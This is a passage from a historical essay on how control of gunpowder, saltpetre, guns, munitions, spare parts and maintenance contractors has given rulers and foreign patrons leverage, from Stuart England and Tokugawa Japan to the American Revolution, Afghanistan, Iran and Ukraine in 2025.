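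The saltpetremen had quotas, and some would dig almost anywhere to meet them. In Oxfordshire, Nicholas Stephens let his workers dig up churches. In 1637 Thomas Thornhill, the saltpetreman for Wiltshire, badly damaged a pigeon house belonging to Christopher Wren, the father of the architect. Wren was an officer of the Order of the Garter and could complain directly to the king, but few victims had such connections. The Crown nearly always sided with the saltpetremen, who even claimed that farming improvements that got in their way were seditious.

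Opponents challenged the legality of the digging in 1606 and won some concessions. James I had more powder than he needed and was selling his stocks, so he could give way without running short. The digging increased again after the Thirty Years War broke out in 1618. Complaints about it were part of the background to the Petition of Right of 1628, in which Parliament tried to limit the king's power over his subjects. In the Grand Remonstrance of 1641, a long list of charges against the government of Charles I, Parliament complained of "vexation and oppression" by the saltpetremen. It also accused the government of storing all the gunpowder in the Tower of London, selling it only under licence and charging more than poorer people could pay.

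Saltpetre was one of about two hundred grievances in the Remonstrance, and disputes over religion and taxes did far more to bring about the Civil War. Still, the digging gave many landowners a personal reason to resent the Crown, and landowners filled Parliament. The digging also failed to free the king from foreign suppliers. In the 1630s Charles struggled to reach a target of 288 tons of saltpetre a year, and his powder mills needed imports to run at full capacity.

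### Illicit powder and the Civil War

While the king's agents dug up pigeon houses for saltpetre, other people made gunpowder without his permission. The wooded valleys around Bristol hid some of this work, and in 1603 the authorities outlawed William Baber, his son and a relative for illegal powder-making. According to Reviews in History, English producers never adopted the German practice of managing nitre-beds, but the Power of Petitioning commentary places nitre-beds in these valleys. Both accounts could be right if the Crown's saltpetremen kept to digging and the beds belonged to illegal makers, who had good reason not to leave records.

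Baber also got saltpetre from the Crown's supply. State papers from 1631 record that he and another Bristol powder-maker bartered with the saltpetreman Thomas Hilliard for "great quantities of his Majesty's saltpetre". They moved it to Bristol at night in sacks and barrels, and made it into powder to sell for themselves. Hilliard had a royal commission to enter other people's property and take earth for making saltpetre, which gave him a good opportunity to divert the king's supply.

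When war began in 1642, Parliament controlled the powder mills in London, Portsmouth and Hull, as well as the stores in the Tower. Charles moved his court to Oxford, which had no ready supply of powder and no craftsmen to make it, so he turned to the illegal makers. One of them, Baber, set up in Oxford and delivered nearly 150 barrels in the first half of 1643. But the Oxford works met only a fraction of the army's needs, and the royalists depended on imports. According to Reviews in History, their shortage of saltpetre probably played a part in their defeat.

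The Crown had spent more than a century building up a domestic supply of gunpowder, then lost most of it when it lost London. Royal control of supply had depended on a few buildings and the loyalty of the people around them. Parliament gained the advantage because it held those buildings, and the poverty or skill of its supporters mattered little.

Parliament then used the same methods it had condemned. By October 1643, two years after the Grand Remonstrance, its agents could search and dig in pigeon houses, stables, yards and outhouses, though only between sunrise and sunset. An earlier draft of the order had excluded dwelling houses. Parliament's supporters had objected to the digging as an abuse of royal power, but any government fighting with guns needed saltpetre. The Baber family, who were on the king's side, did badly out of the war. In 1668 a William Baber was still asking Charles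 II for money owed for powder and described himself as "undone" by his creditors.

### Bengal replaces the English stable

English property owners finally got relief because the government found a better source of saltpetre. The East India Company, which held a royal monopoly of English trade in Asia, had brought back small amounts from India under James I. In several years of Charles II's reign (1660–1685), it imported more than 1,000 tons, over three times the target Charles I had struggled to meet. Saltpetre was also convenient to carry. According to *The Indian saltpeter trade, the military revolution and the rise of Britain* (2011), captains shovelled it loose into the bottom of the hold as ballast they could sell at the end of the voyage, and gave it about 16 per cent of their cargo space.

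Without this source, Britain could hardly have fought its later wars on the same scale. Charles I's 288 tons of saltpetre would have made 384 tons of gunpowder with a 75 per cent saltpetre content. British forces used 647 tons of gunpowder a year in the Seven Years War of 1756–63, and more than 1,600 tons a year in the American war that followed.

English landowners had complained for decades about digging for saltpetre on their property, but the Crown left them alone only once it no longer needed the saltpetre under their floors. It now obtained saltpetre from people in India, who had no seats in Parliament. This fits poorly with the view that rulers make concessions to people whose property or work they need. Losing this small hold over the government didn't make Parliament weaker, however, because the government needed its consent to taxes much more than it had ever needed saltpetre from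 its members' stables.

Britain's conquest of Bengal after its victory at Plassey in 1757 gave it about 70 per cent of the world's saltpetre production. The French blamed shortages of saltpetre for their defeat in the Seven Years War. A defeated government has an interest in blaming its supplies, and France had also been fighting a stronger navy, but the French took the problem seriously enough to reorganise domestic production under Antoine Lavoisier, their leading chemist. Output rose by about half, from 832 tons in 1775 to 1,273 tons in 1784. Britain's control of supply therefore gave it less power over a large country with time to make its own saltpetre than over a rival that needed it immediately.

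### The American shortage of 1775

Britain's North American colonies lacked the time and the chemists to develop their own powder supply. Dick (2013), in *The Gunpowder Shortage*, counts only one working powder mill in the colonies in 1775, at Frankford in Pennsylvania. The colonists had made powder since the seventeenth century, but British laws discouraged colonial industry, and from the 1750s it was cheaper to buy powder from Britain, so the owners let their mills decay. Britain thus gained much of its control over the colonists' powder by selling it to them cheaply, before it tried to withhold any.

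When relations broke down, British officials tried to reduce the colonies' stocks and imports of powder. In September 1774 General Thomas Gage sent soldiers to empty a powder house outside Boston. Rumours of bloodshed spread, and thousands of armed men set out towards the town. In October the king's government banned exports of arms and powder to the colonies. After news of the ban arrived, a crowd in New Hampshire took about a hundred barrels of powder from a royal fort. In April 1775 Gage sent troops to destroy the military stores at Concord, and the first fighting of the war broke out on the way, at Lexington. Days later the governor of Virginia had marines remove powder from the magazine at Williamsburg, and volunteers took up arms to demand it back.

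British officials had good military reasons to seize powder, since the colonists were storing it for a possible war. But several of the seizures brought out more armed opponents than the powder could have supplied for long. The colonists also seized powder themselves. *Enough Gunpowder to Start a Revolution* describes how rebels intercepted the *Phillipa*, a merchant ship that left London in May 1775 with 13,000 pounds of powder for Savannah. The cargo was meant for the trade with Native Americans and for British troops and loyalists.

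When George Washington took command of the army around Boston that summer, he believed it had 308 barrels of powder. In early August he learned from a letter that it had 36, or about half a pound of powder for each man, according to Harrington's *Ammunition Crisis at the Siege of Boston in 1775*. One of his generals said that Washington did not speak for half an hour. The British might have broken the siege if they had attacked before more powder arrived, but they may not have known how bad the shortage was.

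Washington and Congress separately decided to take powder from a British magazine in Bermuda. On the night of 14 August, raiders let a man down through the roof, broke open the doors and carried off about a hundred barrels. Local people helped them, and the governor suspected that these included "White Persons of consequence". The ship Washington sent arrived weeks later, when the powder was already gone.

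American merchants also took advantage of the shortage to charge their own side's army high prices. In December 1775 John Brown of Providence offered the army a ton of pistol powder at six shillings a pound, 50% more than Washington had paid another supplier in October. Boston 1775's *John Brown's Gunpowder for Sale* (2018) describes how Brown spent a couple of weeks playing two possible buyers off against each other to get his price.

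### Why American mills could not replace British powder

Congress and the colonies encouraged people to make both gunpowder and saltpetre. The colonists first had to learn how to make saltpetre, since the available recipes disagreed and some took half a year or more. The new mills produced several thousand pounds of powder before shortages of saltpetre slowed them down. Dick treats saltpetre as the bottleneck throughout, but the colonists also lacked skill in making gunpowder. In a letter of September 1776, Robert Treat Paine, a member of Congress from Massachusetts, reported "great success in making saltpetre" but saw a problem in turning it into gunpowder, and complained that some makers had produced "miserable trash" (*Robert Treat Paine Papers, Volume 3*). Washington also complained about the quality of Massachusetts powder.

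The usual estimate is that the Americans produced only about a tenth of their gunpowder themselves. It goes back to Orlando Stephenson's 1925 article *The Supply of Gunpowder in 1776*, and writers often repeat it for the whole war. Revolutionary War Journal's *Gunpowder and its Supply in the American Revolution*, for example, attributes 10 per cent to home producers and around 90 per cent to the French West Indies. Some of the imported powder, however, came from Dutch merchants on the Caribbean island of St Eustatius, who sold it to the Americans until the British captured the island in 1781.

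Any such share also depends on what counts as domestic. If a Pennsylvania mill turned 75 pounds of imported saltpetre into 100 pounds of powder, the powder was American-made, but the ingredient Americans could not easily replace was foreign. Dick notes that historians disagree about how much the mills produced, but agree that the army would have run out of powder several times in 1776 without imports and captures. The mills began to run out of saltpetre in 1777.

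France was the main alternative. French merchants were already shipping powder through the West Indies when their government began sending secret aid in 1776. Silas Deane, who represented Congress in France, arranged shipments of almost a million pounds of powder. Dick attributes practically all the powder the Americans used in the Saratoga campaign of 1777 to French suppliers. The Centre for Maritime Historical Studies also describes the French supplies as decisive for Saratoga, where a British army surrendered, in its note on Stephenson's article.

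The rebels had replaced their dependence on Britain with dependence on France. The French government helped them because it wanted to weaken Britain, and it could have stopped if its interests had changed. In the 1778 treaty of alliance, the Americans promised not to make peace without French consent. The supply of French powder also limited what Washington could attempt. In 1780 his artillery commander, Henry Knox, calculated that a siege of New York would take more powder than the army could expect to receive that year. This shortage was a major reason for the stalemate in the north.

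British control of supply made the war harder for the Americans, but it didn't stop them from winning independence. It would probably have worked much better against a rebellion without a coastline, or when no other great power wanted Britain to lose. Americans kept buying British-controlled saltpetre after independence, and by the end of the nineteenth century the United States was importing more of it from India than Britain was.

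### Gunmaking under the Tokugawa

Japan's government tried to control guns as well as gunpowder. In 1543 a Portuguese party on the island of Tanegashima sold the local lord two matchlock muskets, which fire when a burning cord touches the powder. Within a decade smiths in several regions were copying them, and warlords used them in large numbers in the civil wars of the later sixteenth century. The Tokugawa family won those wars and ruled as shoguns, or military governors, from 1603 until the 1860s. Under them, some 260 lords governed their own domains.

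The two largest centres of gunmaking were the port of Sakai and the village of Kunitomo. *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, published by MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, says that Kunitomo employed more than 1,000 craftspeople at its peak and supplied the Tokugawa armies. lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* describes how the shoguns brought these makers under control. In 1607 the government gathered the leading gunsmiths at Nagahama, near Kunitomo, and required its approval for orders. It paid smiths even when it had little work for them. By 1673 its standing order was for 53 large guns one year and 334 small ones the next.

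This account appears to follow Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), which historians of Japan have strongly criticised, so its details may be unreliable. But other writers broadly agree that production was controlled and shrank. Craftsmen at Kunitomo also kept their methods secret, and apprentices swore not to reveal them. Keeping gunmaking in few hands became a weakness once the government feared a foreign enemy. The local museum, Kunitomo Teppo, reports that the secrecy lasted until 1818, when a former senior official of the shogunate, who was worried about Russian ships and wanted many more guns, commissioned the gunsmith Ikkansai to write a manual.

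Not all the lords accepted the restrictions. The lord of Sendai, a wealthy northern domain, secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn gunmaking, then set up a hidden gun works that operated until the nineteenth century. He could already buy iron and employ smiths, and lacked only the knowledge, which the shogun relied on Kunitomo's gunsmiths to guard.

### Did the Japanese give up guns?

Besides describing controls on production, Perrin argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for over two hundred years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free. Many people on both sides of the American gun control debate have since repeated this story. In an article that borrows Perrin's title, *Giving Up the Gun*, Enomoto (2018) disputes his account, using the work of Japanese historians to show that guns remained common in the countryside.

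In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who unified Japan shortly before the Tokugawa took power, ordered villagers to hand over their swords, bows, spears and firearms. Enomoto points out that the next article of the order mentions only swords, and that officials mostly tried to stop villagers from carrying swords in public, which marked a man as a warrior. They made little effort to collect guns, and some orders expressly allowed villagers to keep them for hunting.

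Surviving counts support Enomoto. Villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. The mountain villages of Shiiba had 436 guns among 955 households in 1745, nearly one for every two. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. These places may not be typical, since mountain people hunted more. SamuraiWiki cites estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in the whole country at any time, or one for every 150 to 200 people in a population of about 30 million, though such estimates could easily miss unregistered village guns.

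Other evidence makes Perrin's version hard to accept. Lauro's *Displaying Authority* (2012) accepts that gun production and military technology declined, but shows that manufacture continued and that the shoguns' arsenals kept receiving guns. Lords carried guns in processions as signs of power. MLIT's *Guns as Status Symbols* attributes their prestige to "harsh restrictions" that made muskets rare. That may be true of the decorated muskets lords displayed, but the plain guns farmers used to frighten boars were neither rare nor marks of status.

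The controls may have had more effect on the kind of gun available. MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan* says that matchlocks remained the only handheld firearms in Japan until 1854, long after European armies had adopted flintlocks and then percussion caps. But peace and limited foreign trade could explain much of this, because gunsmiths had few customers who needed a better weapon. Whatever the reason, having only matchlocks meant that villagers and warriors had much the same kind of gun.

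### Armed villagers and their lords

If villagers had so many guns, the shoguns' long rule can't have depended on disarming them. The rules treated many guns as farm tools. According to SamuraiWiki (2012), summarising the historian David Howell, the shogunate began to regulate peasants' guns only in 1657 and licensed each one for a purpose, such as hunting or scaring animals. Farmers' guns were nominally on loan from the authorities. Some were supposed to be returned outside the growing season, but families often kept them for generations. Until 1709, farmers with guns for scaring animals were allowed to fire only blanks, so the government regulated the ammunition more strictly than the weapon.

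Villages did much of the daily enforcement. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year. His neighbours thought him selfish and gave it to someone they trusted instead. Villages also had to report repairs and replacements to the domain, so officials had a record of working guns without searching every house.

Villagers rarely turned their guns on their lords. The main exception was the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, when an estimated 14,000 villagers fought a government force of about 120,000. The villagers shot well, perhaps because they hunted, and the government struggled to defeat them even with cannon. The besieged rebels eventually ran short of food and powder, and government soldiers killed nearly all of them, along with their families. One lord took 324 firearms from the few rebels left in his area, but his successor, appointed by the shogunate, gave them back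 in 1639. The successor therefore probably did not think that owning guns made villagers rebel.

In later uprisings villagers fired guns to signal to one another, but not at people. They usually wanted a concession, such as a lower annual tax, and did not try to overthrow the lord. Lords also mostly avoided firing on villagers. Enomoto calls this an informal social contract, in which a lord who broke the rule risked losing his legitimacy. Fear is another explanation. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water, and records show that some villages held back because they feared punishment. But fear of the shogunate alone doesn't explain why lords cared about keeping their villagers' good opinion.

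By the 1860s the authorities themselves were organising peasants with guns into squads. Some squads defended their villages against bandits. Others helped the government put down a samurai revolt in 1864 and an uprising by other peasants in 1866.

### Enforcing a monopoly

The East India Company could collect Indian saltpetre at a few ports, much as West African kings could watch a few trading towns. Elizabeth's saltpetremen had to visit thousands of stables, and each visit added to resentment of the Crown. The shogunate avoided some of this trouble by leaving guns in the villages and having neighbours supervise one another, but it gave up the chance of a real monopoly.

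Concentrated supply was vulnerable to capture. Charles I lost his main powder mills to the enemy, and the colonists took royal powder from forts, ships and magazines. Insiders also caused some of the worst leaks. Hilliard sold the king's saltpetre to illegal powder-makers, and craftsmen at Kunitomo taught their trade to men from Sendai. Stricter rules for buyers would have done little to stop either.

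Disarming a population took much more than controlling production. Japan's strict modern gun laws, which earlier writers traced to Hideyoshi or the Tokugawa, began under the Allied occupation after 1945. American officials insisted that the Japanese government collect weapons from civilians as well as soldiers. By the end of March 1946 the police had confiscated about 396,000 rifles, 384,000 hunting rifles and 898,000 Japanese swords. Each prefecture seems to have had five or six rounds of collection. Foreign troops searched homes in some areas, and police spread rumours that the troops had special detectors. Even then, according to Enomoto, some people buried their weapons deep underground.

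## Ammunition, spare parts and repair as a hold on armed clients

A government that supplies another army can often make that army's weapons useless without collecting them, because they soon need ammunition, spare parts or repairs that only the supplier can provide. In occupied Japan, by contrast, American officials had to send people into houses to find weapons. The supplier is the *patron*, and the government or armed group that depends on it is the *client*.

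After delivering a weapon, a patron can still withhold munitions, spare parts, repair contractors, software and targeting data. How quickly a cut-off takes effect depends largely on whether the client can build up a stock beforehand. A client can stockpile shells and, at greater expense, spare parts, but targeting data goes out of date when enemy forces move, and foreign mechanics can help only while they remain in the country.

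### Ukraine: targeting data and shells

On 3 March 2025, three years into Russia's full-scale invasion, President Trump paused American military aid to Ukraine. By 5 March his government had also stopped sharing some intelligence with Ukraine. Both pauses ended on 11 March, when American and Ukrainian delegations met in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia.

The loss of intelligence affected the fighting first. Ukrainian crews used American coordinates to aim HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, and even a fully loaded crew can do little without a target. A Ukrainian officer quoted in the Daily Herald said that the coordinates had stopped arriving in recent weeks and that Russia could now move its supplies much closer to the front. The last American coordinate that a second officer received for a long-range drone strike arrived on 3 March.

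Accounts differ on how much the Americans cut off. A source told Defense One that the pause covered only intelligence collected over Russian territory (*Even a brief pause in the flow of US arms and intel*, 2025), while a reporter for the *Economist* said that it included HIMARS targeting. According to Meduza's *U.S. pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine affects info about incoming Russian* (2025), Ukraine also lost some information about incoming Russian strikes. Ukraine could partly replace American intelligence with Russian communications intercepted at no fewer than three secret bases the CIA had helped it set up, and with European companies' satellites, though not all of these tracked troop movements.

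The pause in arms deliveries should have taken much longer to matter. AP's *Ukraine will struggle to strike targets inside Russia without US intelligence* (2025) cited experts who thought Ukraine could manage without new shipments for at least a few months. In *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 4, 2025* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War expected the pause to affect the front line within weeks to months, and cited a Ukrainian official who thought American artillery shells might run out by May or June.

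An eight-day pause could hardly have emptied those stores, but it may still have changed how Ukraine fought. *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve, 2025) reports that the US military command in Europe thought Ukraine may have rationed key munitions for fear of a lasting cut-off. The command had kept receiving equipment for Ukraine during the pause and stored it nearby, so deliveries restarted quickly. But it warned that Ukraine might go on saving American munitions in case of another pause, and so miss chances on the battlefield.

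Russia made rapid gains in its own Kursk region during the pause. Ukraine had held an estimated 514 square miles there in August 2024, and by 12 March Russia had retaken slightly more than 70 per cent of it. The Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia’s Kursk* (2025) quotes George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, who acknowledged that "correlation is not causation". Ukraine had been losing ground in Kursk for months, and North Korean troops were fighting there for Russia.

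At Jeddah, Ukraine said it was open to a 30-day ceasefire if Russia also agreed, and the Americans lifted the pauses the same day. Carleton University's *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine* (2025) treats this as proof that a supplier can use intelligence as leverage. The timing supports that reading, although Ukraine gave up very little, because Russia refused the ceasefire.

A client can also lose supplies when its patron wants nothing from it. On 1 July 2025 the Pentagon paused shipments of certain munitions because it was worried about US stocks, and President Trump restarted deliveries about a week later. By then, Ukraine had nearly used up its Soviet and Russian artillery shells and rockets and depended almost entirely on Western supplies, according to the next quarterly review by the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve.

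Ukraine also depends on other countries for repairs. From April to June 2025, a repair centre in Poland ordered 57,885 spare parts for 21 types of equipment. NATO took over the centre from the United States that quarter, and American staff moved repairs of Abrams tanks and HIMARS launchers to Germany. NATO's control may help Ukraine if the United States pauses support again, but many parts for American equipment would still have to come from American manufacturers.

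### The Afghan air force: contractors

A patron that withdraws its mechanics can ground an air force within months, even if it leaves behind the aircraft and ample parts. The United States gave the Afghan security forces about 300 aircraft over twenty years, and air power was their greatest advantage over the Taliban. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), by SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, reports that at the end of 2020 Afghan mechanics did at most 40 per cent of the maintenance on most types of aircraft, and contractors did the rest. The Pentagon pointed out that American forces use contractors too, but SIGAR called the comparison faulty because the Americans relied on American contractors and the Afghans on foreign ones.

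The Afghans could do most of the maintenance on their Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopters, and in 2017 the American-led air training command expected them to do it all without help by 2019. But the United States was already replacing the Mi-17 with its own Black Hawk, which is more complex. The change meant that the air force would not be able to look after itself until 2030 at the earliest. Parts for the Mi-17, however, came from Russia, and the training command gave the difficulty of getting them as one reason for the switch.

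In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its contractors as well as its troops. About a year later, an inspector general's report warned that without contractors no type of Afghan aircraft would stay combat effective "for more than a few months", according to Stars and Stripes' *Afghan air force won’t be combat effective 'within months' if advisers leave*. Contractors stopped maintaining aircraft on site in May 2021, and after June they could only advise Afghan mechanics remotely.

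The share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77 per cent in April and May to 39 per cent in June, according to *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021). For the AC-208, a small armed propeller plane, the figure fell from 93 to 63 per cent. General Sami Sadat, a former Afghan commander, told SIGAR that 60 per cent of the Black Hawks were out of action within months.

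The contractors' departure was only part of the reason. SIGAR, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog*, blamed the combined effect of the withdrawal and a Taliban offensive. The Afghans were flying much more because the United States had almost stopped bombing for them. American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019 and 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came before the agreement with the Taliban. Janes (2021) reports that the Afghans were flying every type of aircraft at least 25 per cent past its recommended maintenance interval. This kept aircraft in the air in June but caused more breakdowns later.

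Munitions ran short as well. Task & Purpose quotes an Afghan speaker who said on 23 July that the air force had no laser-guided munitions left. Other supplies were still in the country, but the Afghans often didn't know where. American-funded contractors ran the computer system that recorded the stock, and they restricted access because the Americans feared corruption. Senior Afghan officials said their staff could hardly get into the system after the contractors left. Field units kept paper records that nobody had linked to the system.

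The loss of aircraft also affected ground troops. The Taliban had cut many roads, so the army relied on aircraft to carry ammunition to its outposts and evacuate the wounded. Some soldiers at isolated bases ran out of ammunition while depots elsewhere were full. Between 6 and 15 August the Taliban took 33 of the country's 34 provinces. Defense One (2022) reports that hundreds of air force personnel escaped to Uzbekistan and Tajikistan in dozens of aircraft.

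The case that the contractors' departure grounded many aircraft is strong, partly because officials had predicted it. It is harder to estimate how much their departure contributed to the collapse of the whole army. SIGAR also lists poor morale, corruption and President Ashraf Ghani's frequent changes of commander as factors. The Pentagon and the State Department mostly refused to answer SIGAR's questions, so it relied heavily on former Afghan officials, who had an interest in blaming the Americans.

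### Iran's F-14s: spare parts

Iran's fighter jets lasted much longer without their patron. The shah, then an American ally, ordered 80 F-14 Tomcats, and Janes counts 79 deliveries before the revolution of 1979. The new government was hostile to the United States, and American sanctions stopped it from openly buying parts. The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019) says that 68 of the aircraft survived the war with Iraq, which ended in 1988, and that Iran was still operating about 24 in 2019. An aircraft counted as surviving may have been unfit to fly, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Iran still had roughly 30 per cent of its original fleet in use forty years after the supplier cut it off.

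It is hard to say how quickly the embargo took effect. The Space Review describes a 1984 CIA report that found the air force was far smaller than before the revolution. By then Iran had been at war for four years, and it had lost its American technicians and dismissed many of its officers. All of this would have reduced the number of aircraft it could fly, even with plenty of spare parts.

Iran kept the rest flying in three ways. The first was cannibalising, or stripping some aircraft to repair others. This works best when different parts fail on different aircraft, because one stripped aircraft can then supply many repairs. If the same pump wears out across the fleet and each aircraft has only one, every repair takes another aircraft out of service and provides a pump that is already old.

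Iran also tried to make the parts itself. An American customs official quoted in China Daily's *Iran gets army gear in Pentagon sale* (2007) said Iran could produce only about 15 per cent of them after 28 years of trying. His job was to catch smugglers, so he may have been inclined to stress Iran's need for foreign parts, but the number of smuggling cases suggests he was broadly right. *Tomcat and Mouse*, a study of the trade from 1979 to 2016, finds that parts for Iran's American-made aircraft accounted for a relatively large share of all US export-control enforcement.

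Some of the smugglers' goods came from the Pentagon. According to the Arms Control Association, a company called Multicore bought F-14 parts from the Pentagon's surplus office in 2000. Officials confiscated the parts and returned them to the office, which sold them again in 2005 to another company, allegedly Iranian. Iran sought parts including the electronics and hydraulics that control the F-14's movable wings. Truthdig's *Pentagon Sold Banned Jet Equipment* reports that congressional investigators later found the Pentagon had sold the public about 1,400 parts usable on the F-14 after announcing that it had suspended such sales, though nobody knew whether any had reached Iran. After the US Navy retired its last F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon shredded aircraft to keep the parts out of Iranian hands, according to National Security Journal's *F-14 Tomcat* (2025).

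The embargo weakened Iran's air force but did not make the government do what the United States wanted. A patron that has stopped all supplies has little left to threaten, although it can still offer to resume them. The Reagan administration tried this secretly in 1985 and 1986, when it sold Iran anti-tank missiles and parts for anti-aircraft missiles, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. Iran's allies there released three hostages, but kidnappers soon took three more. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that Israeli strikes might have destroyed the last of Iran's F-14s, though this was unconfirmed.

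### Stingers and cheap drones

The Stinger missiles that the United States sent to Afghan rebels in the 1980s came ready to use and needed far less support than a fighter aircraft. The rebels could not make more, so the United States controlled how many they had, but it had little control over a missile once a guerrilla had it. After the Soviet army left Afghanistan, the CIA spent millions of dollars trying to buy back unused Stingers.

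How much the rebels depended on Stingers is uncertain. A press report from the time, now in the CIA's online archive, says Soviet and Afghan government forces were losing about one aircraft a day. An American official refused to say whether Stingers were responsible, and the rebels' main defence against aircraft was still the old Soviet-made heavy machine gun. If the United States had stopped sending missiles, the rebels would have lost their best weapon against helicopters but would still have had the machine guns.

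Small Wars Journal argues that the Stinger missile was effective against aircraft but had little or no influence on the Soviet Union's decision to leave Afghanistan. The Diplomat's *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* (2015) reports that many American hawks believe the missile forced the withdrawal. The dates support the journal's argument. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had been looking for a way out before the missiles arrived. The rebels first fired them in late September 1986, and in November he told his colleagues he wanted the war over within two years. The missiles may have strengthened his case by making the war more expensive.

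Small drones are cheaper and much easier to buy than a Stinger. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked four Russian air bases with 117 drones that cost about $600 to $1,000 each. American military intelligence told the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve that the attack destroyed at least ten strategic bombers. But makers in both Ukraine and Russia have bought many of their motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers from China. An army that uses tens of thousands of drones a month needs a constant flow of parts, and China has tightened its export controls on them since 2023. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker, which then had to ration its customers to one battery per drone. Ukraine can reduce its dependence on China by making more parts at home, but until it can make enough of them, a Chinese ban could leave it short of drones even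 though they are cheap.

### Why a patron may not use its hold

A patron that could ground its client's air force may still get nothing by threatening to do so, because the client has to believe the threat. A client should give way if

p × L > C

where *p* is the chance that the patron will carry out its threat, *L* is what the client would lose if it did, and *C* is the cost of the concession. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cut-off would cost the client 100 and the concession would cost it 30. The client should give way if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 30 per cent, and otherwise take the risk.

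If the patron wants the client to win its war, a larger *L* can make *p* smaller. Cutting off a client that would collapse without help means accepting defeat, so the client may conclude that its patron would never do it. Former officials told SIGAR, for example, that the Afghan elite considered their country too important for the United States to abandon. The elite had some evidence for this, since American forces had helped retake Kunduz in 2015 and Ghazni in 2018, several earlier plans to withdraw had stalled, and senior American generals wanted to keep a few thousand troops in the country.

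Clients can therefore have leverage over their patrons, and the weakest clients sometimes have the most, because their patrons fear what would happen if they were defeated. But this leverage lasts only while the patron cares about the outcome. By 2021 two American presidents in a row had decided to withdraw regardless of what happened to the Afghan government. By then Ghani had probably delayed his preparations because he believed the Americans would stay.

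American threats had worked on Ghani when the demand was smaller. In 2020 the United States pressed him to release 5,000 Taliban prisoners in exchange for 1,000 captives from his own side. He objected that the prisoners were one of his last bargaining chips, but gave way after the Americans threatened to withhold aid. In March 2025 the Ukrainian government did not have to estimate *p*, because the cut-off had already begun, and it gave up little to end it.

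Cutting off a client can also damage the patron's own plans. The US command in Europe thought that the March 2025 pause had weakened Ukraine's position in the peace talks and made it harder to end the fighting, which was President Trump's stated aim. A patron that tries to push its client towards a settlement by cutting supplies may therefore encourage the enemy to hold out for more.

A client with another possible patron has less to fear. France sent powder to the American rebels when Britain would not, and revolutionary Iran bought MiG-29 fighters from the Soviet Union. In April 2025, a month after the American pause, a group of more than 50 countries promised Ukraine nearly $25 billion in new military aid, on top of more than $23 billion from NATO allies earlier in the year. But other countries' money could not immediately replace American goods. The Institute for the Study of War had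 noted in March that only the United States could supply many of the advanced systems Ukraine used. Germany's share of the new aid included thirty missiles for the Patriot air defence system, while Russia launched 728 drones and 13 missiles on a single night that July. From the summer of 2025, European governments began paying for American weapons for Ukraine, but the United States could still stop deliveries.

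Stocks also give a client time to adapt. They did so for Iran, which did not have to win a war with its F-14s after 1988. The Afghan air force had only a few months to adapt, in the middle of an offensive. A patron's hold is probably strongest over a client that is fighting for its survival and needs supplies it can't store. The hold is hardest to use if the patron also wants that client to survive.

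### Soldiers and citizens

A patron that forces its client to accept a ceasefire or release prisoners has gained leverage for itself. The demand comes from the patron, even if the client's soldiers and taxpayers agree with it, so such cases don't show whether ordinary people can make either government concede anything.

Foreign supplies can reduce ordinary people's leverage over a ruler by making the ruler less dependent on them. They can also increase it if the patron uses its influence to press the ruler on the soldiers' behalf. SIGAR found that Afghan troops had seen the United States as a way to hold their government accountable for paying them. Many still went unpaid for months, and the troops lost what protection they had when the Americans left.

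Afghan soldiers could still refuse to fight, and many did. In May 2021 at least 200 surrendered at six bases in Baghlan Province, and 26 bases and outposts in four other provinces surrendered after private talks with the Taliban. The Taliban offered money and an amnesty. Refusing to fight on such a large scale gave soldiers leverage and helped bring down a government that many of them thought corrupt. But they bargained in small groups for their own safety and got no say in the government that followed.

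Other Afghans were willing to fight for the government but could not get help from it. In June 2021 Ghani called on the public to take up arms in local militias, which depended for supplies on a client government that was losing its own. A resident of Takhar, in the north, said that militiamen and soldiers there held out for 40 days without support from the central government before the provincial capital fell. Former militia leaders had helped to organise the northern forces, and some were Ghani's political rivals, which was probably one reason he did so little for them. He had to weigh the Taliban against armed rivals at home, much as Allen and Leeson think medieval kings weighed foreign armies against rebellious nobles.

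American arms did not protect the shah of Iran when his own air force technicians joined the revolution in Tehran in February 1979. The technicians fought the Imperial Guard, and civilians took weapons from the arsenals. The next government needed the same skilled people but did not trust them. According to the CIA report described in The Space Review, it attached political advisers to air bases, bribed key officers with consumer goods and exploited rivalry between officers and technicians. A shortage of American parts would have made good mechanics more valuable, but the government tried to keep pilots and mechanics from acting together.

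In Ukraine, citizens and patrons have sometimes pushed in the same direction. In July 2025 thousands of people protested against a law that ended the independence of two anti-corruption agencies, and parliament restored their independence nine days after passing the law. The European Union, whose money Ukraine needed, had also objected, so it is hard to say how much the protesters achieved by themselves.

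Ukraine's patrons and its public pushed the government in opposite directions on conscription. The patrons could send shells but very few soldiers, and by early 2025 the Ukrainian army was suffering from desertions and refusals to fight, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve. In late 2024, American officials had urged the government to lower the minimum conscription age from 25 to 18. The government refused, knowing how unpopular this would be. In February 2025 it instead offered volunteers aged 18 to 24 a package worth a million hryvnias, about $24,000, for a year's service.

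## Which variable predicts popular leverage

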